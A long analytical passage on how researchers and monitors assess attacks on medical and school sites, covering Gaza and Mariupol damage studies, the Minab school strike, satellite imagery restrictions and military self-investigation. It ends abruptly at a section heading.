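Poole, Andersen and colleagues compared damage to medical complexes with damage to other buildings in *Damage to medical complexes in the Gaza Strip during the Israel-Hamas war* (BMJ Global Health, 2024), which covers the first month of bombing, from October 7 to November 7, 2023. They combined a map of 167,292 buildings with damage assessments from satellite images. They counted a medical complex only if it appeared in at least two datasets, which left 106 complexes.

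About 9% of both the medical complexes and the other buildings had damage. The odds of damage were 11% lower for medical complexes (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 1.76). Asi and colleagues found a much higher rate for health sites, but the two results are compatible because their study ran for two more weeks, during the ground assault on Gaza City, and used a different method of detecting damage.

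The interval is wide because so few medical complexes had damage. The published figures fit nine damaged complexes out of 106, or 8.5%, and a rate of about 9.4% for other buildings. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The odds of damage are 9/97 = 0.093 for medical complexes and about 0.104 for other buildings, which gives a ratio of 0.89.
2. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about √(1/9 + 1/97) = 0.35. The other buildings are so numerous that they add almost nothing to it.
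3. The 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.35 = 0.68 on the logarithmic scale, which means multiplying and dividing the ratio by 1.98. That gives 0.45 and 1.76, the published interval.

The true risk to a medical complex could therefore have been anywhere from about 4.5%, half the risk to an ordinary building, to about 15.5%, two-thirds more than that of an ordinary building. If the risks had been equal, about ten of the 106 complexes would have been damaged. At the usual 5% significance level, the difference would have been statistically significant only if four or fewer, or 17 or more, had been damaged. Even if special protection had halved the risk, a study of this size would probably have missed the effect.

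The Pandemic Response Institute's *New Editorial on Civilian Mortality and Damage to Medical Facilities in Gaza*, which summarizes a commentary on the study, treats the equal rates as a sign that medical facilities had no special protection. Poole and colleagues more cautiously report a "lack of evidence of differential damage" and say this raises concerns about how the attackers applied the law.

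The result is weak evidence of deliberate attacks on medical sites, because an attacker who singled out hospitals should have damaged them more often than homes. But if special protection was effective, with planners keeping hospitals off the target list and choosing weapons to limit blast damage, hospitals should have been damaged clearly less often than other buildings. The study found no such difference, though nine cases are too few to rule one out. Equal rates also would not show that the attacker acted lawfully, since one or more of the nine could have been a deliberate attack, and some of the strikes on ordinary buildings may also have been unlawful.

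### Large bomb craters near hospitals

In *Are hospitals collateral damage?*, Kunichoff, Mills and colleagues (2024) measured the distance from each of 592 bomb craters to Gaza's 36 hospitals. They took the crater positions from published maps. CNN and The New York Times had found the craters with image-recognition software and then checked the results by hand, looking for craters at least 12 meters wide, a size that indicates a 2,000-pound bomb.

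Nine hospitals (25%) had a crater within 360 meters, which the study treats as the bomb's lethal range. Thirty (83%) had one within 800 meters, the range for damage and injury. The closest crater was less than 15 meters from Al Karama Hospital in the north. Rafael Castro Delgado, a professor of emergency medicine, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study analyzes the proximity of bombs detonated by the Israeli army* that the study needed more concrete information on these ranges, because deaths depend on many factors. Walls and other buildings can block fragments, so not everyone within 360 meters of a blast faces the same danger.

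The study also reports that a third of the craters fell within 800 meters of a hospital, in zones that make up 14% of Gaza's area. That is more than twice the share that bombs spread evenly over the territory would produce. But hospitals are mostly in towns, where an attacker is likely to find more targets than in Gaza's farmland and dunes. If the 800-meter zones contained a third of Gaza's buildings, bombs spread evenly over buildings would also leave a third of the craters there.

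The area within 360 meters of hospitals made up 3.5% of the land and had 28 craters, or 4.7% of the total. Craters were about half as dense there as in the ring between 360 and 800 meters. Planners may have avoided using the largest bombs very close to hospitals, there may have been fewer targets there, or rubble may have hidden some craters. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

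Craters also capture only one form of attack. The nearest crater to Al-Shifa was about 700 meters away, and CNN's last image of the north dates from November 6, before troops surrounded the hospital. In contrast, *Spatial-temporal patterns and typology of attacks* (Aly, Surapaneni and colleagues, 2025) used data on all kinds of attacks on health care and found hotspots around Al-Shifa, Nasser and Al-Awda hospitals.

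The crater study is more useful for judging precautions and proportionality than whether hospitals were targets. Kunichoff and colleagues argue that harm within a bomb's lethal range is an expected effect of choosing it over a smaller one. The hospitals' locations were public, so planners could have taken the danger into account. Whether the expected harm was excessive depends on what each bomb was aimed at.

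### The sequence of attacks

Forensic Architecture's *A Spatial Analysis of the Israeli Military's Conduct in Gaza* (2024) is built around the order of events, which a damage rate leaves out. The group collects videos, photographs, satellite images and reports, works out where and when each incident happened, and puts it on an interactive map. The map includes incidents that researchers rate "confirmed" or "most likely". A report from one source they consider credible can be enough for "confirmed", even without images. The group defines a pattern as the same or related incidents repeated at different times and places, which may indicate design.

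By August 2024 it had recorded direct attacks on 31 of the 36 hospitals, sieges of 11 and invasions of 10. It describes a typical sequence of an evacuation order, attacks on the surroundings, attacks on the hospital itself, a siege and an invasion. In Rafah, hospitals closed from east to west as troops advanced. Al-Najjar Hospital closed on May 7, 2024, the day after the offensive began, followed by the Kuwait Hospital on May 27 and the Emirati Hospital on May 30.

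Forensic Architecture infers that attacks on hospitals in the far north helped to drive residents out and clear the way for the invasion. Three hospitals there had closed after bombing by October 17, ten days before the ground invasion. This fits the inference, but it also fits a general bombardment of the area the army was about to enter. The group prepared its report for public use and for South Africa, which is suing Israel for genocide. The report's damage rates for July 2024 range from 53% for utilities to 91% for cultural heritage sites, with health facilities at 57% and schools at 75%. It gives no rate for ordinary buildings, such as homes, in the same places, so readers cannot tell which of these rates are high.

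Repeated attacks are harder to explain as a side effect of a single battle. The Patient's Friends Society Hospital burned in an attack in February 2024, reopened after repairs in late June and suffered a second destructive attack in July. The group also found that in the first three weeks, strikes on homes were more common at night and strikes on markets and bakeries were more common during opening hours, both times when more people would have been inside. Comparisons over time avoid some of the problems of comparing different buildings, but people are more likely to film and report a strike that kills someone, which could produce part of this pattern.

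### Building size in Mariupol

In *The effect of conflict on damage to medical facilities in Mariupol, Ukraine* (2025), Poole, Andersen and colleagues tried to infer intent without a comparison group. They found 73 medical facilities in the city that appeared in at least two databases. At least two analysts then compared images of each facility from before and after Russia's siege began in February 2022. By May 20, 56 of the facilities (77%) had damage.

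Poole and colleagues tested for intent using building size, since random fire should hit large buildings more often than small ones. If shells landed at random and small clinics took one hit each on average, clinics twice as large would average two. About 63% of the small clinics and 86% of the large ones would then be hit at least once. The researchers found no link between damage and a facility's height, footprint or volume, and suggest that this may point to intentional targeting.

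The researchers also offer another explanation, that the destruction was so extensive it hit buildings of every size. The test is further weakened because only 17 facilities escaped damage, so the study could have missed a real difference between large and small buildings, and because shock waves from a near miss can damage a building of any size. The researchers did not look for military targets next to the clinics or measure damage to Mariupol's other buildings. They argue that damage on this scale would breach the duty to take precautions whether or not anyone intended it. That argument is more persuasive than the claim of intent, but it also depends partly on what else was near the clinics.

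### Designing a better comparison

A stronger study would match each hospital or school with several ordinary buildings of similar size and construction in the same neighborhood, and apply the same damage rule to all of them on the same dates. This would address two of the main objections to the existing research, building size and the choice of baseline. Poole and colleagues' Gaza study compared medical complexes with every other building in the territory. A damage rate of 9% for the complexes would suggest that the attackers took some care if the rate in the surrounding streets was 15%, but the opposite if it was 5%.

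Researchers could use detailed optical images to tell direct hits from blast damage, such as broken walls on the side facing a crater, and check each site by hand to reduce map errors. They could also limit the sample to places whose coordinates the UN or an aid group had sent to the warring parties, since the attacker could hardly claim not to have known what those buildings were. Van Den Hoek told Sharp that seven damage assessments in Lebanon gave widely different results, so researchers should also test whether their findings hold with more than one damage map.

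Schools would make a better sample than hospitals because there are more of them. If the 475 education sites had the same 9.4% risk of damage as other buildings, about 45 would be damaged, and a count of 32 or fewer would suggest real protection. Clustering would require a larger shortfall, but the test would still be much more sensitive than one based on 106 medical complexes.

Military sites near hospitals are the hardest problem. Researchers can adjust for known bases, visible rocket launch sites and distance to the front line, but satellite images don't show tunnels or basement command rooms. If fighters placed themselves near hospitals, even a careful attacker might damage hospitals more often than matched buildings a few streets away. A damage rate twice that of matched buildings would be hard to attribute to chance, but it could come either from an attacker trying to destroy health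 care or from one that believed, rightly or wrongly, that fighters were using many of the hospitals.

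## How outside investigators check a single strike

To judge whether a particular strike was lawful, monitors have to reconstruct it, because comparing damage across hundreds of buildings cannot show whether any one strike was lawful. They usually work from another country and without the attacker's files. They rely mainly on open sources, which are materials anyone can find or buy, such as phone videos, local news and commercial satellite images.

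The legal rules determine what outside investigators look for. In most cases, investigators try to answer seven questions, and every kind of evidence that helps answer them can be misleading.

| Question | Main evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when did the strike happen? | Landmarks in videos, matched to satellite images; the first posts about it | People repost old footage, and witnesses misjudge times |
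| What did it hit? | Images from before and after; photos of craters and holes | Blast can wreck a building that nobody aimed at |
| What was the site used for that day? | Staff, families, recent photos, websites | A website can outlast a closed school, and no image shows every room |
| What military objects stood nearby? | Satellite images, maps, statements by either side | Tunnels stay hidden, and witnesses may be afraid to mention fighters |
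| Which weapon was it, and who has it? | Video of the impact, fragments, crater size | Someone can move fragments, and several armies may own the same weapon |
| Who died? | Names, ages, family links, burial and hospital records | Early lists can count a person twice or leave out a fighter's membership |
| Was there a warning? | Residents, phone messages, leaflets, military posts | A general evacuation order may never have reached the people in the building |

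Investigators can check each answer against the others. If a video shows a building intact and a satellite image from noon shows it in ruins, the video must have been filmed before noon. But one wrong answer can lead to another. An investigator who places a video in the wrong town will then look for the wrong base nearby.

### Preserving sources

Online evidence of a strike can disappear when people delete posts, platforms remove violent videos, or local websites go offline. In 2020, the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, published the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which gives investigators a common standard for saving such material so that a court could later use it.

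For an online video, the investigator saves the web address, the page's source code, an image of the whole page and the video file with any data embedded in it. The investigator also logs who captured the material and when. Software then calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. If anyone later changes even one pixel, recalculating the hash gives a different result. One copy stays untouched in storage, with a record of everyone who handles it, and analysts work on another.

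A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the investigator captured it. The person who posted the video could still have faked it or given it the wrong date, so investigators have to check its content separately.

A source is also more convincing if someone archived it before the strike. The Minab school's website is strong evidence partly because an archived copy dates from 2025, when nobody had a reason to invent a school there. If the only copies dated from March 2026, a skeptic could suggest that Iran had created the website after the strike.

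### Minab: the time, the place and the building

The location of the Minab strike is well established. Airwars (2026) gives the building's exact coordinates, and satellite images match videos of the aftermath. The time is less certain. An injured teacher put the first blast at about 11:16 a.m., and an Iranian news site gave 11:20. But Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* cites local media reports that the attack on the compound happened around 10:45. The earlier time could refer to other missiles that hit the base or be a mistake.

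Most witnesses describe two missiles hitting the school, but a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three. Accounts differ more on the time between missiles. The teacher said it was less than a minute, and an 11-year-old pupil said a few seconds. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first blast the principal moved children to the prayer room and phoned their parents, and that a second missile then hit that room. That would have taken minutes, possibly long enough for the attacker to see the result of the first strike and call off the second. But the doctor probably has the order of events wrong, because one mother said the school phoned her at 11:08, before any missile landed, and other teachers' accounts also place the move to the prayer room before the strike.

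The evidence that the building was a school is much more consistent. Satellite images show the dividing wall in 2015 and the murals in 2018. Reuters also found an archived website that shows the same colored walls, with girls in class and at play. A local business listing includes a photo of the alley with a sign reading "Girls School". Satellite images from the last months before the strike show playground markings, and one from December 2025 appears to show people gathered in the yard. The deaths of more than 100 pupils and about two dozen staff show that the school was in use on the morning of February 28, which the earlier evidence could not confirm.

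Reuters also found that the school belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard and gave its address as "behind Asef Brigade", a missile unit. That does not make the school a military objective, because a school run by an armed force is still a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action. Neither Reuters nor Airwars reports any sign of fighters or weapons inside.

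Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the whole site to Congress in May as an active Guard base. That may be true of the buildings on the other side of the wall, but Reuters could not confirm that the Guard was still using them.

### The pattern of hits and the weapon

Satellite images show signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters. The explosions destroyed the school, flattened another building and punched a hole in the roof of a third. Reuters then used software to search a wider area for changes on the ground and found no other strikes within five kilometers between February 28 and March 2. The search also flagged the town cemetery, where people had dug rows of graves for the children. The software detects any disturbance, so someone has to look at the images to see what caused it.

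One stray missile could not have produced this pattern, which suggests that the attacker chose the buildings individually. The pattern does not rule out that a missile meant for a neighboring building hit the school, but people briefed on the Pentagon's inquiry say the school itself was coded as a target.

The best-known evidence about the weapon is a video that Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency published on March 8. It shows a missile hitting a building in the compound, with smoke already rising nearby. Reuters dated the video to February 28 by comparing it with footage of the aftermath and satellite images from that morning, when the buildings were still standing. Four of the five munitions experts Reuters consulted said the missile was probably a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile launched from ships and submarines. The fifth thought it was a glide bomb. The investigative group Bellingcat,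 which worked out where the video was filmed, noted that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

The video does not show the missile that hit the school. An Iranian state-controlled newspaper later published photos of missile parts laid out on a desk in front of the ruins, and two of the parts match Tomahawk remains that Houthi fighters had displayed in 2025. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the photos or generated them with AI. Even if the photos are genuine, someone could have carried the parts over from the base, and Reuters could not confirm that they came from the school.

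US government material supplies some of the missing evidence. The US Navy released images of a destroyer launching a Tomahawk that day, and a strike map the Pentagon presented on March 4 has a mark at Minab's location. President Trump said on March 9 that Iran might have Tomahawks too, but no US official has offered evidence for this. Even without the leaked findings of the US inquiry, the missile, the map and the pattern of hits together make it very likely that the United States struck the school.

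The witnesses describe a notice from the school, which began sending children home after news of the first strikes on Iran. Many parents had half an hour or less to collect them. The witnesses do not describe a US warning. The United States could argue that circumstances did not permit one, since a warning would have alerted the base on the first morning of the war. That argument would be reasonable for the base, but it depends on the planners having believed they were attacking only the base.

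### Counting the dead

Airwars has recorded at least 157 deaths, all by name. It identified 123 of the dead as children, none older than 13. Its researchers used dozens of sources, including interviews with parents, funeral reports and tributes from sports clubs. They also built family trees linking siblings and parents, which helps prevent double counting. They initially left two dead relatives of an injured girl out of the minimum count because they didn't know the relatives' names. Both later turned out to be on the list already.

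Airwars does not count a name in its minimum if the name comes only from a government official. Two children named by the local prosecutor are therefore on its list but not in the minimum. The minimum could still be slightly too high, because two boys on the list may be the same child. Their surnames differ only in the order of two Persian letters, and one is eight years old while the other's age is unknown.

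Other totals are higher. Iranian state media gave an early figure of 168, which Airwars uses as its upper limit. In April the prosecutor lowered the toll to 156, including a six-month-old fetus, after an investigation that relied partly on DNA tests. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40% of the bodies were unidentifiable at first, so early totals may have counted some people twice. The most widely repeated figure, 175, comes from the Iranian Red Crescent. Many reports give it as the toll at the school, but Reuters, which could not confirm it, describes it as the number killed in Minab that day, so it may include people who died at the base.

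Four months after the strike, Frankel wrote for the Associated Press that the full story was still unknown (*A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). In an investigation that cited Airwars' list of names, the Associated Press wrote that it was unclear whether the military would publish the formal results of its inquiry, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). The military's investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but outsiders had no access to those interviews. In July, Stewart and Ali reported that members of Congress were also asking for the findings (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

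### How Airwars grades its confidence

Airwars grades two things separately: whether a particular force carried out the strike, and whether the strike harmed civilians.

A strike is "declared" if the attacker has acknowledged it and "likely" if the evidence points to one force that has not acknowledged it. Lower grades cover single-source claims and strikes that sources attribute to different forces. The top grade for civilian harm, "confirmed", requires the attacker to accept that it harmed civilians. "Fair" means that at least two credible sources report the harm and that a strike by the suspected force is likely or declared. The lower grades are "weak" for reports from a single source, "contested" for competing claims about responsibility, and "discounted" for reports that later evidence has undermined.

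Airwars grades Minab "likely" and "fair". "Fair" is the highest grade for civilian harm that a case can reach until the attacker admits it, even with 157 named victims and an identified missile, as in this case. Cooper told Congress that the incident "correlated" with a US strike, but Airwars did not treat this as an admission. Airwars also ignores denials, so Trump's suggestion that Iran was responsible did not lower the grade.

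An attacker therefore cannot weaken a case by denying it, but can keep its grade low by saying nothing. Counting only "confirmed" cases would leave out what the Associated Press called the deadliest reported strike of the war.

### What the evidence can show under each rule

| Rule | What outsiders can often show | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Only military objectives may be attacked | What the building was, and for how long | The military advantage the attacker expected |
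| Presumption of civilian use | Visible signs that should have raised doubt | Whether anyone had doubts |
| Target verification | What a feasible check would have found | Which checks staff carried out |
| Proportionality | Who died, and who was likely to be there at that hour | How many deaths planners expected, and what they weighed them against |
| Warning | Whether people received one, and how long they had | Why the attacker gave none |
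| Special protection of medical units | Whether a hospital was working, and whether staff received a warning | The intelligence behind a claim of harmful use |
| Duty to cancel | The time between impacts | What the crew or headquarters could see |

At Minab, the outside evidence is strongest on the first three rules. It comes close to showing a failure of target verification, because that duty concerns what was feasible as well as what people knew. But it does not show what any commander knew, which is central to a criminal case.

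The death toll is limited evidence about proportionality, because planners who believed the school was part of a naval base may have expected no civilian deaths there. Their estimate could have been worthless even if they followed every step of the procedure.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the neighboring clinic was a target. Airwars reports that the missiles hit a pharmacy next to the school and that a pharmacy technician who worked at the clinic died. If planners aimed at the clinic, the rules on medical units, including the duty to warn, would apply to it. If missiles aimed at the school caused the damage, it was a side effect of the same mistake.

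### When companies withhold satellite images

Much of the early reporting on Minab used images from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Customers normally receive the images within hours, according to SpaceWar.

On March 6, six days after the strike, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Arana (2026) reported in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* that within a week the company had extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. On April 4 Planet told customers by email that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so (Shakil, 2026). The hold also covered images taken since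 about March 9. Planet said it would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

The other large American supplier, Vantor, also limits who can order new images or buy old ones of areas where US and allied forces are operating. According to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), Vantor said no government had required the limits. Both companies have US government contracts.

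US law allows the government to order such a hold through a condition in satellite operators' licenses known as shutter control. According to CJR, the government has never formally used it. A 2020 revision of the rules requires any restriction to cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary. A request that companies accept voluntarily may not have to meet that requirement.

#### The security argument

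Planet said it was concerned that Iran could use the images to target allied forces and civilians. That is plausible, because a picture a few hours old can show where aircraft are parked, and one taken after an attack shows the attacker which missiles missed.

CJR reported in May, however, that there was no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any US supplier, and that Iran had its own sources. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the case for delaying the release of images but argued that two weeks would solve the targeting problem. Lair suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing discoveries. Two weeks may be too short for radars and hangars, which don't move, but a hold of many months seems to protect little if Iran can get similar images elsewhere.

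#### The effect on monitors

The Minab investigation benefited because the strike came before the restrictions. Under the two-week rule, images from February 28 would have reached investigators on March 14, five days after Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks. Under the indefinite hold, they might never have arrived. Investigators would still have had older images of the wall and murals, the school's website, the video and the names of the dead, but probably not the sharp images they used to locate the seven explosions and help date the video.

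Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that delays in getting satellite images mainly affect how certain investigators can be early on. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours matter most, because the two sides are still disputing what happened. Late images can still help establish the facts, but by then an official account may have gone unchallenged for weeks.

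#### Substitutes

Investigators have turned to other suppliers, including Airbus, which sells sharp images for a few hundred dollars each, and the European Copernicus program, which gives its images away. Bellingcat used Copernicus radar data to map damage in Iran and the Gulf. But each pixel in the program's sharpest optical images covers a square of ground ten meters wide, so a building 50 meters long and 20 wide fills about ten pixels. That may be enough to show that a building has collapsed, but not to find a hole in its roof or a playground painted beside it.

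The Washington Post used satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media to study damage to US bases. Kelevitch (2026) reports in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the newspaper located 128 of these images and checked 109 of them against Copernicus images. It found at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. The images appeared genuine, but a warring party chooses which ones to publish. CJR reports that older Planet images showed ten damaged structures missing from the Iranian set.

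Foreign suppliers can also limit access to satellite images. Kelevitch reports that by mid-July European export controls had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a diplomatic request from Washington. Some evidence, such as the list of names from Minab, did not depend on satellites, but Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, told CJR that people in power are starting to require expensive satellite images before they believe reports of civilian harm.

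#### Whether the limits still stand

Restrictions on satellite imagery of the Middle East appear to remain in place, at least in part. Planet said in April that it expected its hold to last until the end of the conflict. In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that the company had restored its imagery of the region. If so, the change was partial or did not last. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) summarized a New York Times report in November that described restrictions across much of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no US forces are officially stationed. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) also listed Gaza and southern Lebanon on November 30. Some images still get out, including a Planet picture of a Saudi airport, taken on September 18, that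 appears in Abdel-Ghani's article.

The limits may become more formal. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), published on December 2, the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imagery industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily supply images of the same areas.

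## What only a military's own records can show

Only the attacker's records, not satellite images, could show whether software suggested a target. After at least one strike, the US military said it did not know whether software had done so.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car, and Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few meters away, died. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's computer vision had helped find the targets.

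The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, and the Air Force chief of staff signed a condolence letter to the family. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, identified the victim as al-Rawi. When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

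Both statements could be true. If a file has no entry for AI, an investigator who reads it will find no indication of AI, even if it was used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says they have not covered the technology used to choose targets. The second statement is more worrying because it suggests the command could not match a death it had accepted to its own list of strikes from a single night. But there may be a classified log that the spokesperson had not seen.

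The case does not show that AI contributed to al-Rawi's death. Moore was describing the operation in general, and even if Maven detected the car, the mistake may have been failing to notice the man beside it.

### How missing labels distort a comparison

If nobody recorded which strikes used AI, researchers trying to measure its effect on civilian harm could not separate those strikes from the rest, even if the Pentagon disclosed all its records.

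Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes, half of them with AI. The AI-assisted strikes harm civilians 4% of the time and the others 2%. Researchers without the military's records have to guess which strikes used AI, and they get 30% of each group wrong. The strikes they label as AI-assisted include 350 that were and 150 that were not, so the rate of harm in that group is (350 × 4% + 150 × 2%) / 500 = 3.4%. In the other group it is (150 × 4% + 350 × 2%) / 500 = 2.6%. A doubled risk looks like an increase of about 30%. If the researchers guess at random, both groups have a rate of 3% and the difference disappears.

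If strikes were labeled at random as AI-assisted or not, a benefit to civilians would be as hard to detect as a harm. A military that believes AI protects civilians therefore has its own reason to record when it was used.

The strike file would need to show how AI was used, not just whether it was, because software may have detected an object in a video, ranked a target that analysts had already chosen, or summarized the intelligence on it. Some of this information already exists. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Staff would have to copy that disclosure into the strike file.

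### How the US military checks itself

The current US policy grew out of a New York Times series on deaths from airstrikes and the August 2021 strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives. In August 2022 the Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which listed 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on the program, some at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and others inside the regional commands.

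The plan's two most important parts for checking compliance were a shared database and red teams. Every command would record incidents of civilian harm in the database, using the same format. The red teams would challenge the assumptions behind military plans, partly to catch mistaken identifications before a strike.

By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, according to an evaluation by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog. That month two senior officials separately proposed eliminating the Center or shrinking it drastically. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the program stopped anyway. The Army stopped funding both the database, which was due to enter use in October 2025, and the instructors who trained red teams. The steering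 committee had not met since December 2024.

ProPublica reports that Central Command's team also shrank from ten people to one, though the command refilled a handful of jobs for the Iran campaign. The Center had 40 civilian staff at its height and had trained 212 people from the commands and other agencies before the cuts, according to The Intercept (2026).

#### The inspector general's finding

The inspector general concluded in May 2026 that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* goes further, describing this as a finding that the Pentagon is violating the policy and the law. The evaluation ended in September 2025, five months before the war in Iran, so it is not evidence about Minab. Some of the failings predate the cuts. For example, the steering committee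 did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into the plan.

The Pentagon's policy chief said the department was complying because it had appointed the senior official the law calls for and the Center still had full-time staff. He declined to draw up a compliance plan. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General replied that the law also requires this official to oversee compliance with the policy, including uniform standards for recording data and investigating allegations. The inspector general's position fits the text of the law better, because appointing someone to oversee a policy does not show that anyone is carrying it out.

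In an earlier review, in 2021, the inspector general found that Central Command and its units had followed the rules for choosing and striking targets, but that their paperwork on civilian casualties was incomplete. Central Command was therefore "unable to substantiate" that its units had followed national policy. Critics of the program say that the law of war and the targeting rules already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. The review partly answers them, because it shows that a force that follows the rules still needs records to prove it.

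The gap remained in 2026. On the day the inspector general's report came out, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The canceled database could have helped corroborate them.

### The unpublished Minab inquiry

On March 10, 2026, a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report on the Minab strike, according to Amnesty International USA. Investigators reportedly submitted their work in April. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Cooper had told Congress the investigation was "coming to an end". Senior officers were still reviewing the work in July, when a group of senators complained about the delay (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

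On October 15 Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the November 3 midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's account, adds that the report had been almost finished for months. By early December there was still no public sign of it.

The military normally reviews the intelligence behind a strike like this one separately from the command's own investigation, but there may be no such review in this case. CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered one, and Crust News quotes an official's complaint to CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation". The Jerusalem Post describes the review as delayed. Without it, the database entry that led to the strike may never be fully examined, even if the main report comes out.

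The military can have good reasons to withhold parts of such a report, such as protecting a source or a possible prosecution, but an election date is not one of them. The senators also asked for much less than the whole file, arguing that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting" of what happened (Office of Senator Gallego). The Pentagon has published far more than that before. In April 2016, less than seven months after a US gunship destroyed the MSF hospital in Kunduz, Central Command released a redacted investigation of more than 3,000 pages.

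The report is still secret, but in September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission said the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use. The Pentagon could release its evidence of what commanders knew, which would test the mission's conclusion and might also clear some of the people involved.

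### Israel's fact-finding process

In 2014, Israel set up a permanent team of officers outside the chain of command, the General Staff's Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, to collect evidence on unusual incidents. The team passes its evidence to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. It has access to strike files and can interview the people involved, which no outside monitor can do. But its findings are normally confidential, and the chief lawyer's staff also advise commanders on which attacks are lawful.

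A military can investigate its own strikes quickly. On April 1, 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, which had cleared its convoy's route with the military. Within days the military published its main findings, dismissed two officers and reprimanded several commanders. Most of the victims were foreigners, and their governments demanded answers.

That outcome is unusual. The British research group Action on Armed Violence reviewed 52 cases from October 2023 to June 2025 in which the Israeli military had said it was investigating or would investigate harm or wrongdoing by its forces. In 46 cases, the military had found no fault or announced no outcome. Only one case led to a prison sentence, for abusing detainees. The sample came from English-language news reports, so it is not a complete record of the military's investigations, and some cases may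 have been slow. The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the military closed a case after careful review or ignored it.

### Telling the attacker where the hospitals are

Compliance would be easier to check if everyone agreed on what the attacker knew about a site. In several wars, the UN's humanitarian office has run notification systems, often called deconfliction, to establish this. A hospital or aid group gives the office its coordinates, the office forwards them to the warring parties, and each party is supposed to add the site to its no-strike list. A hospital is protected whether or not it takes part, but if it does, the dated message proves that the attacker had been told.

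In Syria, the UN sent such coordinates to Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition. In 2019, bombs hit several of the listed hospitals in the rebel-held northwest. A UN board of inquiry examined a small number of attacks there. In a summary released in April 2020, the board found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out several of them. The board did not name Russia, which left the arrangement in June 2020.

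Some Syrian doctors believed that the list of registered coordinates had guided the bombers. That is possible because some hospitals had moved into basements and caves to hide from aircraft, and their locations would have been new information to an attacker. A large hospital on a main road risked less by registering. Without the attackers' records, nobody can say whether pilots used the list, ignored it or never received it.

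Encryption could reduce the danger. Some methods let two parties compare lists and learn only which entries appear on both, so an air force could check its targets against the UN's list without seeing the other hospitals or revealing its own plans. But to find every hospital, an attacker could submit a dense grid of points across a city. The UN would need to limit the number of queries, which a force with thousands of targets would resist.

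The people who fire must also know that a site is protected. The Kunduz hospital was on the US no-strike list, but the gunship's crew had taken off without the list loaded on the aircraft. World Central Kitchen had also informed the Israeli military of its convoy's movements before the convoy was struck. A shared list protects a site only if staff consult a current copy before each strike, and only the attacker's own log can show whether they did.

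### The Red Cross digital emblem
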